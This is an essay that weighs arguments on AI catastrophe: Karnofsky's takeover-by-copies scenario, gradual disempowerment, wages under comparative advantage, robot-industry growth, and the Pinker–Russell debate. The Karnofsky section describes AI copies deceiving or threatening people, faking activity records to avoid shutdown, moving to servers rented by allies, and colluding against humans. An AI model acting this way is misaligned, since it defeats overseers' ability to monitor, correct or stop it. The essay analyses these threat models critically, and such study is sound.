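Even less capable machines can cause accidents. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI controlling nuclear weapons could kill millions by behaving unexpectedly, and that flawed systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones. They mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which only follows a list of conditions stored on tape. If machines stay brittle, this kind of catastrophe is therefore more likely, provided people put them in charge anyway.

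### Human ability in very large numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems could overthrow humanity even if they were no more capable than people. Many other accounts of an AI takeover assume a machine far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy at the time, leaves aside why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity.

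Karnofsky imagines a system that appears around 2036 and can do anything a person can do when working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He calculates that its developer could use the computing power from training to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips.

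The size of this workforce depends on how much training the system needs. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of text, and running it takes about two FLOP per weight for each token it writes. The number of weights cancels out, which leaves

copies = 3D / (s × T)

where D is the number of training tokens, s is the number of tokens each copy writes per second, and T is the number of seconds in a year, about 31.6 million. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. If each copy writes ten tokens a second, which is faster than people speak, the same computing power would run about 150,000 copies for a year. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens would yield about 950,000. The formula ignores the text that the copies have to read, which would lower both numbers.

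Karnofsky relied on a forecast that a human-level system would need vastly more training than the models of his day. If it needs only about as much as current models, the number of copies would at first be closer to the staff of a very large company than to the population of a country. But the developer would probably own many more chips than it used for training, and each copy could work around the clock.

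Adding copies helps only with work that at least one copy can do. A million copies of a system that can't plan a supply route still can't plan one, so this threat model requires competence at nearly everything that matters for taking over. The copies wouldn't need bodies. Karnofsky suggests they could pay, deceive or threaten people into acting for them, and operate military equipment remotely. To prepare for attempts to switch them off, they might fake the records of what they are doing or have human allies rent servers elsewhere.

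He also considers whether rival companies' AI systems would keep one another in check, and replies that this won't help if the systems cooperate against people. Such cooperation is a large assumption, since even copies of one program might be rivals.

### Cheaper, even if no better

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no machine has to attack anyone. They argue that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't work without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and most consumers earn the money they spend by working.

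If machines become a cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, employers and governments will have less reason to look after people. Firms that keep human staff will tend to lose business to firms that don't. The companies that profit can spend some of the money lobbying against restrictions, so people who lose economic power may find it harder to regain it through politics.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

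The machines in this account have to be good value, but they don't have to be better than people. They also have to cover nearly every role, because otherwise people who lose one kind of job can move to another, as they did after earlier inventions. People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

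Some of the political effects could start before machines are better than humans at most things. A government might be able to replace its soldiers and tax clerks with machines while hospitals still needed human nurses. It would then have less to fear from a rebellion or a tax strike.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would notice what was happening and form movements to oppose it. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but think competition would weaken it.

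Jedlička is right that cheaper machines don't guarantee disempowerment, but he doesn't show that the resistance would win. He also thinks the most serious disruption may come from how people react when they expect advanced AI, even if it never arrives.

### Why a superior machine's owner might hire a person

If people kept well-paid jobs, they would also keep some of their influence. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith explained how people could keep such jobs even if machines were better at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the tasks for which they give up the least other work.

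Suppose that a machine and a person can both write reports and settle customers' complaints.

| | Reports per hour | Complaints per hour | Reports given up for each complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The machine is better at both tasks. Its owner can run it for eight hours a day and has 40 complaints to settle. If it works alone, it spends four hours on the complaints and writes 80 reports in the other four. If the owner hires the person to settle the complaints, which takes the person eight hours, the machine can write 160 reports. The person's help is worth 80 reports to the owner, but the person could have written only eight in those hours. Both gain from any daily wage worth more than eight reports and less than 80.

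This works because the machine's time is scarce. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same point, that people run short of time and AI runs short of computing power. An owner who can get a second machine, however, will compare the person's wage with the cost of that machine. The highest hourly wage worth paying is then

w = (h/m) × r

where h and m are the numbers of complaints that the person and the machine settle per hour, and r is the hourly cost of another machine. In the example, h/m is one half. If all machines are busy with work worth $100 an hour, renting one costs about $100, and the owner can afford to pay the person up to $50.

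If machines are so plentiful that renting one costs little more than running it, the person's wage collapses. A $50,000 chip that lasts five years costs about $1.39 an hour, including electricity. If one chip can run the machine, the person's work is worth at most 70 cents an hour, less than a tenth of the American minimum wage, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in settling complaints.

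One of Smith's readers suggested that AI would become extremely cheap, as microchips and solar panels have. The reply on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, was that a lower physical cost doesn't reduce the opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else the machine could be doing. That is true as long as every machine has other valuable work to do. But if owners keep adding machines, they will eventually have to put them to less valuable uses, and the opportunity cost will fall too. People's pay therefore depends on whether demand for machines' work grows faster than the supply of machines.

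Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid human jobs are possible, as he stressed when he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that if AI can replace workers at every task, they might earn too little to survive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a comparison with horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

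A wage can also stop supporting a person because living becomes more expensive. A square metre of solar panels delivers about 255 kWh a year, worth roughly $25 at 10 cents per kWh. A square metre of wheat yields less than a kilogram of grain, worth about 20 cents. Farmers still grow wheat because panels are expensive and people will buy only so much electricity. If the owners of machines wanted vastly more electricity, they could outbid farmers for much of the land, and food prices would rise.

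Even a good wage wouldn't rule out relative disempowerment. If the machines' output grew a thousandfold and people's earnings doubled, people would be richer but would control a far smaller share of the economy. Comparative advantage also applies only when both sides trade, so it doesn't protect people from an owner, or a machine, that can take resources instead of trading for them.

### Machines that build more machines

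To replace people permanently, machines would have to run and rebuild their own industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how fast such an industry might grow. They describe their research note, *The Industrial Explosion*, as rough.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to develop in three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras, and plan production better. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, even without better robots. Robots would then take over the physical work and build the factories that make more robots. In the last stage, very small machines would assemble products almost atom by atom.

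Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a robot industry would take to double for the first time. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note misprints both figures as billions). If these manufacturers made only new buildings and equipment, their capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less.

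Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to about a year because new factories are expensive and slow to build.

Existing robots are much less productive. If one worked at 30 to 50 percent of a person's speed, as UBTech says its Walker S2 does, it would need 20 to 33 months to pay for itself even if it never stopped or broke down. Davidson and Hadshar give their own result as about a year in the main text but as "a few years" at the end of an appendix.

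They also expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots might have to double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. Suppose it takes three doublings and the first takes a year. The first three then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

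The doublings never take more than six years in total, however many there are. About 30 doublings would turn the 100,000 humanoids built so far into 100 trillion, or 12,000 for every person alive. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth could power that many if each used as little energy as a human body. If robots never became easier to make, the same growth would take 30 years.

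The six-year result depends on extending past trends far beyond anything manufacturers have experienced. Under Davidson and Hadshar's most optimistic assumption, their method gives a final doubling time of less than a second, which shows how unreliable such an extension can be. They acknowledge that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly and delay everything.

Davidson and Hadshar use fast-breeding animals to estimate a more realistic upper limit. A fruit fly matures in a week and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in good conditions a population can double within days. A rat population can double in about six weeks. These animals have brains and complicated bodies, so physics allows complex things to multiply this quickly.

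How fast fruit flies multiply is weak evidence about how fast a robot industry could grow, however. A fruit fly grows by eating yeast and fruit, which already contain the proteins and sugars it needs, whereas a robot industry has to start from ore. An industry also has to make chips, furnaces, trucks and thousands of other products in the right proportions, while flies make only more flies. Humans are the only animals that have built an industry, and even their fastest-growing populations take nearly 20 years to double.

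In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits from natural resources. They also consider whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. That might not require full automation. If people still had to do one hour in every hundred of a country's industrial work, the same workforce could support up to a hundred times as much production as it could by itself. Further growth would require more human workers, but the country might already have far more weapons than its rivals.

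### Power, chips and checkpoints

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker writes that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors, power supply and robots. The extract in Popular Science quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on an AI that instantly designs a better chip for itself but then has to wait for somebody to manufacture it.

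Richards and colleagues develop this into an argument against the risk of human extinction. AI depends on people to mine metals, run power stations, build data centres and lay internet cables. An AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity would presumably understand this and keep people alive. If companies began to automate the whole supply chain, people could intervene at each major step. They think full automation will take a long time, because robots improve more slowly than software.

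The argument is strong against a sudden takeover by machines that plan to do without people. It doesn't cover misuse or accidents, since a terrorist or a malfunctioning weapon may destroy the supply chain anyway. And while machines that depend on people would have a reason to keep them working, they would have no reason from this argument to leave them free.

The checkpoints are useful only if somebody stops at them. A company makes money by automating a mine, and no single mine seems to be the one that makes humans unnecessary. Davidson and Hadshar expect countries to press ahead for the sake of wealth and military power. But the steps are large, slow and easy to see. A government can find a power station more easily than a copied file, and robot factories would take years to build.

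Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Their counterexample is the late Devonian period, over 350 million years ago, when plants changed the atmosphere as they spread and diversified. This may have helped to wipe out about three quarters of all species, including many animals more intelligent than any plant. The example is a good reply to anyone who treats intelligence as the cause of extinction, but it also means that something can be disastrous without being superior or wanting anything.

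### Jets, eagles and cattle

Pinker's best-known reply to these warnings is that a designed machine could be brilliant without wanting power. Jets have surpassed eagles at flying, he writes in the Popular Science extract, but nobody worries that they will "swoop out of the sky and seize our cattle". Eagles evolved to hunt, but engineers gave jets no such motive. Similarly, people often want to dominate their rivals because their ancestors competed for mates and resources. Intelligence helps them do it but isn't the source of the desire.

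Pinker rejects the suggestion that a machine would at least have to protect itself to achieve its goals. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he pointed out that a honeybee dies when it stings, because natural selection favoured the colony's survival over the bee's. He also noted that his phone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet.

The analogy counts against the idea that ability automatically brings ambition. It doesn't answer concerns about misuse or gradual disempowerment, because neither requires ambitious machines. People have used jets to destroy cities, which is an example of misuse.

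Russell agreed on the podcast that machines won't develop a will to dominate, and said he knew of no serious thinker who considered that the problem. He worries about machines that pursue a goal that omits something people care about. Suppose a program controls 100 units of river water and has to maximise the harvest, which grows with the square root of the water used. Leaving 10 units in the river would reduce the harvest by only about 5 percent and might save the fish. But the goal doesn't include the fish, so the program uses all the water.

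Pinker answered that a system which pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent, and that no sensible engineer would give it much power. Russell replied that adding goals doesn't remove the difficulty, because any number of goals combine into a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will still leave out something people value. He said that nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things they value because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

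Pinker also said that engineers should thoroughly test any system before giving it control of anything. Russell agreed, but doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an error in the chip's arithmetic. Testing a powerful AI would mean simulating everything it might do in the world.

Pinker argued against Russell that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee a machine's failures, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee how people will react. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could outwit everyone at every turn, but a machine can do great harm without predicting everything. If people have already given the program control of the water, it can drain the river without outwitting anyone.

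Russell's argument therefore depends on how much a machine controls and how well it pursues its goal in that area. A thermostat with a badly chosen goal can only make a room uncomfortable, but a program that runs a power grid could do far more damage, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. Greater ability makes omissions from the machine's goal more dangerous, because the machine can find options its designers never thought to forbid.

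Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, though he admits that this also raises hard problems, such as the possibility that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He nevertheless said in 2020 that he didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make the machines safe or strictly limit their development.
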